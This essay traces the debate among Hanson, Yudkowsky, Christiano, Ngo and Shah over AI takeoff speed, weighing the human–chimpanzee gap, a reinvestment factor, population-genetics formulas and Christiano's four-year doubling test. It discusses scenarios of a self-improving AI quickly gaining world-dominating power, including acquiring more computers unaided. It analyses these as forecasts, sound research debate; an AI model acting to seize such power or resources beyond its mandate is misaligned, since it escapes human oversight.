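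In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky gave the name "reference class tennis" to disputes over which past cases to base a prediction on. Another blogger had grouped the singularity with prophecies of a new world, which had allegedly always failed, while Hanson grouped it with past accelerations in growth. Both said they were taking the outside view, but they reached opposite conclusions. Yudkowsky was right that past statistics can't decide which cases belong together. But the same objection applies to treating the human–chimpanzee gap as the natural precedent for AI, since that is a reference class with one member.

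### Hanson after 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated live in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. Yudkowsky argued for the motion that, compared with the farming and industrial revolutions, first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world. Hanson argued against it. The motion did not mention the origin of humans, the one transition in Hanson's economic series where the first movers had taken nearly everything.

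In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, Hanson reports that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 after it. He called this a "win", using the quotation marks himself, and noted that contrarians usually win such debates. Twenty fewer people took a side afterwards, so the clearest effect was to make the audience less sure.

By then Hanson was concentrating on the size of individual innovations. He thought it quite unlikely that one team would find an architectural change powerful enough to take an AI from tiny to world domination within a few weeks. He had also suggested that social skills separated humans from chimpanzees. A commenter objected that if chimpanzee-level and human-level AIs differ only slightly in design, one group could take that small step in secret and then run the result on cheap computers until it developed a powerful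 culture of its own. Hanson's usual reply, that useful systems need thousands of small insights from many people, answers this objection only if the step from chimpanzee-level to human-level AI is larger than the comparison makes it look.

Hanson returned to the subject in 2014 with *I Still Don't Get Foom*, a response to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He described intelligence as an average of abilities at many mental tasks, which depend on many separate parts of the mind. He wrote that humans have much the same parts as other primates, but theirs differ enough to let innovations spread through culture. On this account, a small change in the brain had an enormous effect only because it let people share innovations. He still thought it implausible that a single project with a tiny share of the world's resources would overtake everyone else in weeks.

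Hanson continued to argue against Yudkowsky after chatbots brought AI risk to a much wider public. His list of media appearances, *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, records several interviews on the subject in April and May 2023, including a podcast episode called *Why Eliezer Yudkowsky is Wrong*.

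## Yudkowsky in 2013: reading a returns curve from the fossil record

In 2008 Hanson had asked Yudkowsky to connect his ideas to data. Yudkowsky tried to do so five years later in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a long report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that is reprinted as the final chapter of his and Hanson's e-book. He now wanted to rely less on resemblances between AI and past upheavals. Instead, he proposed drawing curves of the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning what a mind gains by putting thought into improving thought, and using history to rule some of the curves out.

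Yudkowsky's first evidence about the shape of the curve comes from human evolution. Here the curve plots intelligence against the total amount of natural selection that has acted on brains. He thought it was "linear or moderately superlinear", meaning straight or bent gently upwards. If good changes to the brain had become much harder to find, the curve would have flattened. As in 2008, he saw no sign that each improvement had taken ten times as long as the one before.

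### The reinvestment factor

In 2008 Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor as an example of explosive growth. In the 2013 report he borrowed its multiplication factor, k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. For a mind that improves itself, k is roughly the amount of further improvement each unit of improvement produces.

If k is below 1, self-improvement dies out. For example, if a million units of mental work yield a gain equal to their natural logarithm, about 13.8 units, reinvesting that gain raises the next one by only about one part in a million. With k this low, companies could build AIs as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann and find them not worth the money. If k is slightly above 1, AI speeds up growth gradually, much as human inventors do now. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson. If k is far above 1, the result is an intelligence explosion,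 and Yudkowsky's first argument for expecting one is the hominin record.

The speed of growth also depends on how long each round of reinvestment takes. One reader of *New report* was puzzled that a savings account looks more explosive than a pile of uranium when judged by k alone. The first reactor's k was above 1 only with the 0.6 per cent of neutrons that came out late included. Growth had to wait for those neutrons, so the neutron level took two minutes to double. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

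Yudkowsky expected an AI to prefer short rounds. An investment that grows by 0.1% every hour grows more than 6,000-fold in a year, which easily beats one that returns 100-fold after a year. An AI would therefore rewrite its code or rent more computers before it waited for anyone to build a chip factory. We might learn something about k from hominin evolution, but we can't learn how long an AI's rounds would take.

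### Why a more efficient brain might grow

When he announced the report, Yudkowsky gave one idea as an example of what would be new to readers. He argued that the growth of hominin brains shows that extra brain tissue became more worth having, but doesn't directly show how much intelligence it added. He had sketched the idea in *Hard takeoff* in 2008, suggesting that the human brain had settled at a new size because its software had improved.

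The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. Natural selection should roughly balance the body's uses of energy, so that a little more would produce the same number of extra descendants whether it went to the brain or the immune system. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20. If the animal already thinks well enough to outwit every deer it meets, more thinking is useless to it, and its descendants should evolve smaller brains. Hominin brains grew instead, and Yudkowsky concluded that better algorithms had made additional brain tissue more valuable. This is similar to the Jevons paradox in economics, where people may buy so much more lighting when it becomes more efficient that they spend more on it in total.

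Efficiency doesn't always have this effect, and Yudkowsky used hot dogs to show why. Each bun takes one unit of work, but the first sausage takes one unit, the second two, the third three and so on. Nine hot dogs take 54 units, nine of them for the buns. Making the buns with no work would save nine units, which is too few for the tenth sausage because it takes ten. A brain could be in the same position if one part became much more efficient while another part took a lot of resources to enlarge. Hominin brains kept growing, so he thought they were probably not stuck in this way.

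Because the step from *Australopithecus* to humans did not need a hundredfold increase in brain size, Yudkowsky rejected theories in which steady gains in intelligence always require exponentially more hardware. He admitted that the change in size was very weak evidence of what a larger brain would do with the same algorithms, since he credited most of the difference to better algorithms. He also thought it pointless to forecast AI from the growth of computing power alone, because each improvement in algorithms changes how much a given computer can do.

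The Jevons argument has a gap, however, because it assumes that energy for the brain was about equally hard to obtain throughout hominin evolution. If hominins found richer food or began to cook it, they could have supported larger brains even if their algorithms, and the benefits of extra tissue, stayed the same. And if González-Forero's model is right and brains expanded without direct selection for their size, the argument fails at an earlier step, because selection was not acting on the benefits of extra brain tissue as the argument assumes.

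The same reasoning is also awkward for Yudkowsky when applied to recent humans, whose brains have shrunk since the late Ice Age. He accepted in a footnote that efficiency gains might now be shrinking the brain. He said this need not make people stupider, but would mean that either thinking or brain size had begun to bring smaller returns. A commenter under *New report* called this circular, since Yudkowsky had no measure of those returns apart from brain size. The objection is largely right, but it applies equally to the earlier period, when brains were growing. If growth is evidence of rising returns, shrinkage is evidence of falling ones. The shrinkage also comes at the human end of the record, which matters most for predicting what lies beyond humans.

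Childbirth might explain why brains stopped growing, because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Yudkowsky doubted that humans were right at this limit, since some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survived. Another commenter replied that we would see this even in a species at the limit. Head size varies partly by chance, so selection would keep the average low enough for most births to go well while some mothers still died. This is a good reply, and it makes the end of brain growth weak evidence about returns in either direction.

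### A curve through three fossils

Yudkowsky put about 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. He anticipated the complaint that he had picked three named points that suited him. He answered that throat shapes, tools and the remains of campfires also "just sort of look linear", or a bit better than linear, but he offered no measurements to support this impression.

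The skull averages collected by Tattersall and colleagues allow a rough check. Over Yudkowsky's intervals, mean brain volume grew by about 160 ml per million years from *Australopithecus afarensis* to *Homo erectus*, then accelerated to about 300 ml per million years from *Homo erectus* to late Ice Age humans. The percentage growth rate was almost constant, at 27 and then 28 per cent per million years. The dates don't match the skulls well, since the *Homo erectus* skulls in this average come from Java and China and are less than 1.8 million years old. Three averages are also too few to show whether brains grew steadily or in bursts. Still, neither calculation suggests a tenfold slowdown.

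It is much harder to say whether intelligence rose in a straight line. One reader of *New report* asked what a linear or exponential increase in intelligence would mean, since Yudkowsky hadn't shown that intelligence could be measured on a numerical scale. Someone who counts each doubling of brain size as one step up will draw a different curve from someone who counts each extra 100 ml, and the fossils give no basis for choosing between the two scales.

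Yudkowsky also made an argument that didn't depend on dates. If returns had fallen steeply, the leading species should have slowed down and others should have nearly caught up. For example, chimpanzees should have acquired a protolanguage in the long time hominins took to get from a simple protolanguage to full grammar. He noted that one species dominates wherever intelligence matters, whereas none of the millions of poisonous species has taken over by being far more poisonous than the rest.

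But chimpanzees would catch up only if selection pushed them towards language too. The argument is also based only on living species. Humans did have close competitors, including the Neanderthals, whose brains may have been larger than ours. The gap between humans and other living animals looks so wide partly because those competitors are extinct.

### If selection shifted towards brains

The 2008 argument had left open whether returns were falling while stronger selection made up for it. Yudkowsky now considered that if selection on brains had been a thousand times as strong after *Homo erectus* appeared, the last 1.8 million years could have involved as much of it as all earlier animal evolution.

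He thought a shift in this direction, if not of this size, had almost certainly happened. The total selection in a species is limited. As he had explained in *Hard takeoff*, when one trait decides who breeds, other traits have less influence. But selection can concentrate on a single trait. Contests between humans are much more likely than contests between scorpions to depend on who has the better brain, and as hominins did more with their brains, their rivalry would have depended more on brains.

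Five years later, Christiano made a similar idea famous. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes him as writing that evolution can easily start selecting for a skill it had not selected for before, because the payoff from that skill may change very quickly. Christiano used this to argue that AI development need not repeat the human jump, whereas Yudkowsky had used his version only to ask how steep the returns curve was.

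Yudkowsky argued that selection on brains could have been intense even though human brains still look like enlarged chimpanzee brains, because genes that depend on each other have to spread in order. If gene B helps only animals that have gene A, selection can't favour B much until A is common, and a gene that depends on both has to spread later still. Stronger selection speeds up each step, but the steps still happen one after another, and a few hundred thousand generations were too few to build a complex new organ.

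He then used population genetics to argue that returns could not have fallen far. Suppose a new mutation gives its carriers 1 + s times the average number of surviving offspring, in a population of N individuals. Two approximate formulas describe what happens to it:

- the chance that it eventually spreads to everyone is 2s;
- if it does spread, the process takes 2 ln(N)/s generations.

In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent chance of spreading to everyone. If it succeeds, it takes 2 × ln(500,000) / 0.03, or about 875 generations, which is roughly 22,000 years at 25 years per generation. Population size makes little difference, since the same mutation would still need about 614 generations among 10,000 individuals. The size of the advantage matters far more. At 0.3 per cent, the chance of success falls to 0.6 per cent and the time rises to about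 8,750 generations.

The average value of a new mutation is its chance of spreading times its benefit, or 2s × s = 2s². If the benefit of each mutation falls tenfold, the same number of mutations produces a hundredth of the gain. Yudkowsky concluded that a small gap between chimpanzee and human minds, a great deal of selection and steeply falling returns could not all be true, because evolution would then have achieved very little. If geneticists found signs of enormous selection on hominin brains, he would take that as a reason to think humans are vastly smarter than chimpanzees.

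The limit is looser than Yudkowsky suggested. He had been shocked to read that Hawks and colleagues (2007) thought human genetic change might have become a hundred times faster since farming began, but he wrote that even this would not allow the returns on each mutation to have fallen much. But by the formula above, a hundredfold increase in the supply of helpful mutations would make up for a tenfold fall in the benefit of each.

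A more serious problem is that s measures offspring, not intelligence. When people compete, someone slightly cleverer than a rival may win the whole prize, so the advantage in offspring can stay large while the gains in ability shrink. Yudkowsky recognized this for sexual selection, where everyone tries to mate with whoever seems even slightly smarter, and said that people should lower their estimates accordingly. But rivalry over food, allies or status can have the same effect, and such rivalry was his own reason for thinking that selection had shifted towards brains. Stronger rivalry makes the formulas a poorer guide to how much each mutation improved thinking.

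The possible shift in selection also weakened an argument for his own position. A hard takeoff would be more likely if each improvement made the next one easier. In *Hard takeoff* he had described brain improvement over time as "linear or accelerating", but in the 2013 report he accepted that stronger selection could make progress speed up even if each unit of selection produced the same gain as before. He therefore declined, in a footnote, to infer accelerating returns from the large gap between chimpanzees and humans. He kept the weaker claim that returns had not fallen much.

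### Folding in the curve

Yudkowsky used the same curve to predict what a self-improving AI would do, but he let the AI's own intelligence, instead of natural selection, determine how fast it moves along the curve. He called this "folding in" the curve.

Let x be all the improvement work done so far and F(x) the resulting intelligence. Under steady natural selection, x grows at a constant rate. Once the intelligence does the improvement work itself, dx/dt = aF(x), where a is the amount of improvement work each unit of intelligence does per year. If F is a straight line, F(x) = bx, then intelligence grows exponentially. If F curves upwards, it grows faster still.

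Yudkowsky still expected self-improvement either to fizzle out or to explode, and now called the two outcomes a "bottleneck" and a "breakthrough". A mind would get stuck low on the curve unless it could find improvements comparable to those evolution made over a long time, in which case it would climb at an increasing speed. He thought few minds would fall in between and make slow, steady progress, and that those would be moving towards the explosive region anyway.

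A straight returns curve doesn't create this divide by itself, because exponential growth can have a doubling time of a minute or a thousand years. A comment under *Hard takeoff*, evidently by Yudkowsky, gave a better reason: possible speeds cover an enormous range, and only a narrow part of it would look gradual to humans, so an AI's progress will probably seem to us either negligible or explosive. Another commenter objected that AI progress is limited to human speeds at first, because humans may spend many years doing all the work of improving it.

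The objection matters because Yudkowsky's divide applies to minds improving "without outside help", while real AIs have engineers. Suppose the engineers contribute improvement work at a constant rate h, so that dx/dt = h + gx, where g = ab. Starting from x = 0, the AI's share of the work at time t is 1 − e^(−gt). This share rises smoothly from a tenth to nine-tenths in about 2.2/g, slightly more than three times the AI's doubling time if it worked alone. If that doubling time is a year, the handover from humans to AI takes about three years, and if it is a day, about three days. In both cases, slightly weaker AI comes before stronger AI. A straight returns curve is therefore compatible with a continuous takeoff at almost any speed.

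Folding in the curve requires a value for g, which measures how fast a mind can design better minds. Fossils can't provide that value, because the speed was zero for nearly all of hominin history. *Homo erectus* may have been much better than *Australopithecus* at making tools and finding food, but neither tried to design better minds. Yudkowsky had to assume that the abilities natural selection improved would also be useful for designing minds, and that the ability to design minds would improve at a similar rate.

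### From natural selection to engineers

Even a perfectly measured curve for natural selection might be a poor guide to how hard AI is for human engineers. Yudkowsky thought engineers should find each stage easier. Evolution has almost never produced a freely rotating wheel, because a half-formed wheel is rarely useful, but engineers can imagine the finished wheel and work towards it. One useful gene also needs 875 generations to spread, which makes evolution's head start of hundreds of millions of years less daunting. He considered whether our existence might hide how unlikely intelligence was to evolve, but concluded that the period from *Australopithecus* to humans was too short to contain such an unlikely step.

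It is reasonable to expect foresight to beat blind search, but natural selection tested vast numbers of complete animals in the real world. Engineers lack that resource and might need some of the information it produced. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope goes further and calls evolution a bad analogy for AI training, because what animals learn in their lifetimes is lost when they die.

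Yudkowsky wrote that he would be astonished if engineers took eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and then needed another ninety to reach the human level, since evolution took far longer to produce *Homo erectus* from scratch than to get from there to *Homo sapiens*. Humans and chimpanzees also share most of their brain structures. He compared chimpanzee intelligence to a cake and human intelligence to the icing, and thought it would be strange if engineers could bake so much cake and then fail to make the icing.

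He gave no figure for how long the last step should take, but his reasoning supports a rough estimate, assuming that brains took 500 million years to reach the level of *Homo erectus* and that engineers' effort is proportional to the amount of selection. If selection on brains was steady, the final 1.8 million years correspond to about three and a half months of engineering. If selection became ten times as strong after *Homo erectus*, they correspond to about three years, and if it became a hundred times as strong, to 29 years. Reaching the ninety years that would astonish him takes an increase of slightly more than 300 times, and his thought experiment about selection had used a thousand. An increase that large may well be unrealistic, and he said he had allowed for stronger selection. But the prediction is only as reliable as his estimate of that increase, which he never stated as a number.

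Yudkowsky recognized that the two curves could have different shapes. Engineers might find everything up to *Homo erectus* far easier than evolution did, and the last step only slightly easier. He thought this was possible but improbable, because nothing we have observed suggests such an irregularity. He also noted that an AI with the general intelligence of *Homo erectus* might be unusually good at programming, and could then help with the last step.

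In a footnote, he imagined a visitor from the future telling him that the two steps had taken equally long. After the shock, he would conclude that engineers had matched *Homo erectus*'s performance without building anything like its mind, using a method that did not extend to what humans can do. His example was chess programs, which beat people at chess without thinking as people do or gaining other human abilities. He would still find it too surprising to believe that anyone could build an actual *Homo erectus* mind and then have so much trouble reaching *Homo sapiens*.

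He deserves credit for writing this down in advance, but it also makes his underlying belief hard to refute. Nobody builds AI by reconstructing extinct hominins, so a long delay before the human level could always mean that the earlier systems never resembled *Homo erectus*. AI abilities have also developed so unevenly that people can't agree on when, or whether, AI passed that level.

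## Christiano in 2018: evolution was not trying to make chimpanzees useful

In 2013 Yudkowsky used the hominin record to estimate how much each improvement to a mind is worth. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that the record is a poor guide to AI because natural selection and AI developers select for different things. His few paragraphs on chimpanzees surprised many readers, and at least one credited the passage with making a continuous takeoff seem more likely.

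Christiano's general argument for a continuous takeoff was that people usually build a slightly worse version of a thing before the thing itself, so they would have slightly worse AI before they had incredibly intelligent AI. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world, bringing growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. He thought this kind of reasoning had a great track record in the history of technology, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

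Chimpanzees are a difficult case for Christiano because if AI went through a similar stage, developers would have a nearly useless system shortly before they had an overwhelmingly powerful one. He considered this the best argument for a fast takeoff, but still a weak one.

### What selection rewarded

Christiano's one-line summary was that chimpanzees "are nearly useless because they aren't optimized to be useful", which Yudkowsky quoted when the two discussed the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). His argument starts from the claim that natural selection continuously improves a species at whatever currently helps it leave offspring, but that the species can change extremely fast in other respects.

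A chimpanzee's success depends only a little on designing technology, doing science or building up knowledge over generations, and Christiano thought evolution eventually produced humans only because of this slight dependence. Because it is so slight, there could easily be simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at these things but that selection had never favoured. Once these skills matter more to success, selection starts to improve them, and an ability that had barely changed for millions of years improves rapidly.

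One objection is that selection always favours fitness, and humans, having taken over the world, are extremely fit. Christiano answered that taking over the world was a side effect, for two reasons. Selection can't favour skills for the value they will have to an animal's distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain far less from human intelligence than groups do and barely benefit from passing on what they know.

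AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems at every stage. Christiano argued that if someone could raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much and train a less capable AI that would still transform the world. He concluded that progress in usefulness was much more likely to be "linear". That claim is stronger than his argument needed, since steady exponential progress would also give people warning. He accepted that something like the human jump often happens within a single training run, but said it does not happen across the whole field.

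*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, published the same month by the research group AI Impacts, makes the same objection to the analogy. In its account, evolution favoured the short-term ability to prosper physically and socially, and it is quite unclear whether humans were disproportionately better at this than earlier hominins. If so, developers aiming for human-like success could probably build something with a chimpanzee-sized brain that was like a human but somewhat less capable.

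Population figures give this some support. Hanson estimates that the human population doubled every 9,000 generations in the hunting era. Each generation was therefore only about 0.008 per cent larger than the last, so early humans did not suddenly begin to multiply. But the estimate is rough, and population size depends on food supply as well as ability, so the growth rate can't show how humans fared against rival hominins.

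Christiano accepted much of the 2008 analogy. He agreed that humans had become much more capable than chimpanzees very abruptly by evolutionary standards, that simple changes to the brain may have been enough, and that humans had come to dominate other species as a result. But he denied that we can infer from this how AI's usefulness will grow when people are trying to increase it.

A reader suggested a harder comparison, between von Neumann and people of average intelligence, who have brains of about the same size but are much worse at making technology. Christiano replied that his argument still applied but was a bit weaker here, because evolution comes closer to selecting for technical ability in humans than in chimpanzees.

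### A steady process that looks like a jump

Suppose, for example, that natural selection adds 100 points of improvement to a species in every period and divides them between foraging and invention. For eight periods, good foragers leave the most offspring, so foraging gets 99 points and invention gets one. In the ninth period the advantage switches to inventors, perhaps because the animals now live in groups, and invention gets the 99 points. The last column gives the score for a developer who makes equally fast progress but puts 99 points into invention from the start.

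| Period | Foraging | Invention | Total | Developer's invention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1 | 100 | 99 |
| 4 | 396 | 4 | 400 | 396 |
| 8 | 792 | 8 | 800 | 792 |
| 9 | 793 | 107 | 900 | 891 |
| 10 | 794 | 206 | 1,000 | 990 |

Invention gains eight points in the first eight periods and 99 in the ninth. The example has no threshold, the total never speeds up, and the developer sees no jump. But someone who measured only invention would see a thirteenfold rise and might suspect a threshold in the nature of thinking.

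However, a different assumption would produce the same evolutionary history. Suppose that invention can't get past a few points until an animal has the memory and planning ability that come with about 790 points of foraging. The developer would then have to spend the first eight periods on those prerequisites and would see invention leap in the ninth, as it did in evolution. We can't tell from the hominin record alone which assumption is right. Christiano's argument requires skills that developers can improve early, and most of the later debate was about whether culture and general intelligence can be improved early.

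### How far the human case can shift beliefs

Christiano did not have to prove his explanation. He pointed out that its prior probability (how likely it seemed before anyone considered the human case) limits how much that case can teach us about intelligence.

Let J be the hypothesis that intelligence is jumpy, so that usefulness leaps at some point even if developers pursue it all along. Let E be the gap between humans and chimpanzees. By Bayes' rule, learning E multiplies the odds of J by

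P(E | J) / P(E | not J).

The top of the fraction can't be more than 1. If J is false, there is some probability p that selection shifted in the way Christiano described. If such a shift would certainly produce the gap, the bottom of the fraction is at least p, so the odds of J can rise by a factor of at most 1/p.

Someone who starts with a 10 per cent belief in J and gives Christiano's explanation a probability of one half can raise their belief in J to at most 18 per cent. If they give the explanation one in ten, the limit is 53 per cent, and at one in a hundred it is 92 per cent. The remark is correct, but it strongly supports Christiano only if his explanation was fairly likely to begin with. The support is also weaker if a shift in selection would only sometimes produce so large a gap. People can't easily say what probability they would have given the explanation beforehand, because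 Christiano offered it to account for the gap.

In 2013, Yudkowsky already considered it almost certain that selection had shifted, so the idea was not invented later to rescue a theory of AI.

### Weaker generality, sooner

Christiano disagreed with people who expect a hard takeoff when AI crosses a universality threshold, beyond which it can learn on its own and, given enough time, reach any level of ability. They think of weak AI as a person with a handicap that gradually shrinks. An AI with no handicap would be above the threshold, so they expect it to cross the threshold and take off sometime before the handicap is gone. Christiano argued that if universality is very useful, designers will get it as early as they can, even if it makes their systems slower or more expensive.

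In 2021 Yudkowsky summarized Christiano's argument as the claim that AI will become general at an earlier stage of development than primates did, and so will be weaker than humans at that point. He found the claim very plausible but denied that it implied a smooth takeoff. The claim also resembles his own 2008 suggestion that AI might be more effective at early stages than hominins were.

Christiano thought that an AI at the chimpanzee's stage would look nothing like a chimpanzee, and would almost certainly have been powerful enough to give its owner a decisive advantage in 2018. He also found it conceivable that a mind only as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would beat humans badly at both.

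One of Christiano's remarks fits poorly with the claim that AI projects never undergo a shift like the one in evolution. He thought developers could already build universal AI in 2018 but didn't because it would be very slow and universality wasn't important to performance. If so, developers were not selecting for universality and might suddenly start once it mattered to performance. Generality could then jump in AI much as it did in hominins. His argument would still imply that usefulness would not jump, provided that the first general systems were at most slightly better than the specialized ones they replaced.

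### The four-year test

Christiano made the disagreement testable by predicting a four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling. In the fast takeoff he argued against, growth would go from 3 per cent a year to 3,000 per cent without a period at 30 per cent in between.

The word "complete" in Christiano's prediction matters because it means the four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval starts. Before realizing this, one reader thought the prediction was true by definition, since an economy that doubles in a year has also at least doubled over any four years that include it.

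The test allows a very quick takeoff. Suppose that growth starts at 3 per cent a year and that the growth rate then rises smoothly, multiplying by the same factor, a, every year. The four-year doubling comes first if

a + 1/a⁴ ≤ 2,

which holds for any factor from 1 up to about 1.93. If the growth rate multiplies by 1.9 every year, the first one-year doubling begins less than four and a half years after growth leaves 3 per cent. Christiano would have called that a slow takeoff.

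Economic output is also an indirect measure of what AI can do. If laws or slow adoption delayed the use of AI for several years, the economy might miss the four-year doubling even if the technology had improved smoothly. Neither doubling has happened yet.

### Cliffs in the landscape

A blogger called tristanm objected in *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that Christiano had assumed too much about what direct selection looks like. The post restates the argument in terms of loss functions. A loss function scores how badly a system is doing, and training is meant to lower that score. Imagine every possible design as a place on a map, with its loss as the height of the ground. Evolution and gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, both move downhill in small steps, without information about the map as a whole.

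According to tristanm, a process that takes small steps can suddenly get much better at something only by going down a very steep slope or over a cliff. Human evolution therefore suggests that the landscape of intelligence has cliffs. A process that always takes the steepest way down should find more of them than one that crosses the landscape while optimizing for something else. On this view, selecting for intelligence directly could make sudden change more likely.

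The inference to cliffs is hasty, because invention rises sharply in the example above when selection changes direction and moves down an ordinary slope at its usual speed. Hominins have also had more than 200,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees, which is plenty of time for small steps to add up to a large change. One of the post's readers defended Christiano similarly, arguing that evolution may have begun to select for intelligence very late and then made fast but continuous progress.

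But tristanm was right that Christiano had not shown that direct selection avoids sudden jumps. Whether it does depends on the shape of the optimization landscape, which nobody has mapped. Christiano concluded that evolution gives weak evidence for discontinuous progress, while tristanm thought it gave hardly any evidence either way.

tristanm also doubted that developers would select for intelligence directly. They had mostly used narrow proxies, such as skill at a game, and might never have a true measure of intelligence to replace them. Christiano could answer that developers need only judge the finished systems by how useful they are. That is a reasonable answer for the field as a whole, but it leaves open what happens between one finished system and the next.

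### Would breeding for culture have been smoother?

Ngo gave Christiano's reply its usual name, the changing selection pressures argument, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). Issawiki's *Changing selection pressures argument* defines it as the claim that selection favoured scientific ability or cultural accumulation only late in hominin evolution, whereas AI developers will favour something similar throughout AI development. Ngo concentrated on culture because an early form of culture is much easier to picture than an early form of science.

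Christiano gave a 50 per cent probability that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 per cent probability that developers will continually pursue all the simple but powerful changes to their AIs. He called these questions very hard to make precise.

Chimpanzees have good memories and social skills, but they are very poor at language, imitation and teaching. Ngo gave a 45 per cent probability to the explanation that best supports Christiano's argument, which is that selection had not acted directly on these cultural skills. Speakers gain nothing from language without listeners, and listeners may be lied to, or may learn something useful and never return the favour. Selection on individuals could therefore miss skills that would benefit everyone. But altruistic behaviour faces similar obstacles and has evolved anyway, in some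 cases by starting among relatives. Ngo found it hard to see why early culture would not have done the same if it was even more useful.

Christiano put 40 per cent on culture being of little use to animals whose other mental abilities are weaker. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability q, a chain of copying lasts 1/(1 − q) attempts on average, counting the one that fails. Raising q from 90 to 95 per cent lengthens the chain from 10 attempts to 20, and at 99 per cent it lasts 100. Small improvements in memory or attention could then make culture far more valuable, even if a breeder had been selecting for culture all along. He put the remaining 15 per cent on cultural skills being too complex for such animals to evolve, which would also mean that other abilities have to come first.

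In the discussion below the post *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that of course there were simple changes, since humans could hardly have evolved otherwise. Ngo explained that he meant changes that about 100,000 years of moderately strong selection for culture could produce. He then suggested a clearer test. If someone bred monkeys for their progress towards a technological civilization until they built one, would that progress be much smoother than human evolution was? Shah thought it would, provided the breeder could reward early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo leaned slightly towards no.

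This is the best version of the question because it keeps the biology and changes only what is selected for. Nobody can run the experiment, so the two men were comparing intuitions about the result.

### Can developers miss something simple?

Ngo also worried that developers might overlook an important idea for years, as the AI field had when it dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons*. He suspected that researchers who had never seen an example of cultural learning would not have predicted huge benefits from it in chimpanzees. He admitted that AI developers do have humans as an example, but they don't understand well how human intelligence works.

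Christiano could point out that in technology generally, overlooked ideas seldom cause a sudden jump when found. AI Impacts had verified only about five cases in which a single advance was worth more than roughly ten years of earlier progress. Ngo thought AI might be different because computing power keeps growing while an idea goes undiscovered. If better ideas and more computing can substitute for each other, the growth in computing smooths progress out. If they multiply each other's effects, an idea found late will cause a much larger jump than it would have earlier. Ngo was very uncertain but thought AI was moving towards the second situation.

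Shah thought this missed Christiano's point that evolution "wasn't trying, not that it was dumb". He preferred to avoid words like "trying" and "dumb" and talk only about what gets selected. Evolution did not select for early culture because culture did little for an individual's fitness, whereas developers select for usefulness, and culture contributes to that. He thought even developers as blind as evolution would produce a continuous takeoff if they kept choosing the most useful systems. He added that humans are far better than evolution at long-term planning, and that cleverer researchers might cause more sudden jumps, as with nuclear weapons.

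Christiano compared human evolution to his own education. After years of studying physics, he could learn abstract algebra much faster than a typical beginner. Someone who tested only his algebra would see a sudden leap, but it would be odd to call his earlier neglect of algebra an oversight, since he had been trying to learn physics.

Shah was right about what Christiano had argued, but the physics example also supports Ngo's argument. The earlier study made the algebra easy, so trying to learn algebra from the start would have removed the leap only by making the early progress slow. And choosing the most useful system available does not guarantee that the next one will be only slightly better. Ngo noted that GPT-3's developers had not aimed for everything it could do. They had trained it on a task that was easy to measure and hoped that its skills would generalize. They could judge its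 usefulness only once they had a model to try, and that model was about a hundred times the size of the previous one. The fewer and larger the steps between models, the less often developers can make corrections, and the more a new model's usefulness depends on what happens inside a training run.

Another commenter used Ngo's probabilities to argue that Ngo should have changed his mind more. If Christiano needs a yes to both of Ngo's questions, and the answers are independent, the probability that he is right is only 0.5 × 0.3, or 15 per cent. Shah objected that simple changes to chimpanzees might equally support Yudkowsky, since there could also be undiscovered simple changes to neural networks. Ngo replied that he had gone several levels down into one part of the debate, and that at each level he became less sure he was arguing about the right thing. He judged Christiano's argument plausible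 but "far from fully convincing", and moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. He thought it would be more useful to class both Christiano and Yudkowsky as expecting a fast takeoff, and to compare them with people who, like Hanson, expected AI merely to move the economy to a faster rate of exponential growth.

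## The 2021 dialogues: what one example shows about possible minds

On 14 September 2021, at Ngo's request, Yudkowsky went through Christiano's 2018 essay section by section and typed his reactions into a chat channel. Christiano joined him that evening, and the discussion continued on and off until 24 September. Cotra, Shulman, Ngo and Shah also took part, as did Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

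### A fact about the space of designs

Yudkowsky began by agreeing that the curve would probably look somewhat different for developers who aimed at general usefulness, since natural selection had not favoured it in either chimpanzees or humans. He could already see a difference in GPT-3 and in MuZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned to play board and video games. Each could handle a wider range of tasks than he would expect of an animal with so simple a mind, though he thought their generality was shallow.

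He denied that this made the human case irrelevant. Natural selection works by adding genes, and it did not add very many between the apes and us. The existing genes had spread because they helped apes live as apes, yet a modest addition to the ape mind produced one that could handle metallurgy and nuclear physics. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about what follows from this. Yudkowsky inferred that some designs for minds "eat whole swaths of domains at once", whatever traits selection was favouring when it produced them. He thought evolution never produced an animal 95 per cent as general as a human with 10 per cent of the impact, because the underlying technology of thought does not work that way.

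Yudkowsky also complained about how Christiano had argued. He thought a proper reply would have explained the shape of the curve relating selection to ability in hominins, then redrawn it for engineers who reward usefulness. In his view, Christiano had only pointed out that the circumstances were different and then gone back to assuming that progress is smooth by default. Yudkowsky imagined an opposite essay that assumed a fast takeoff and criticized each argument for a slow one.

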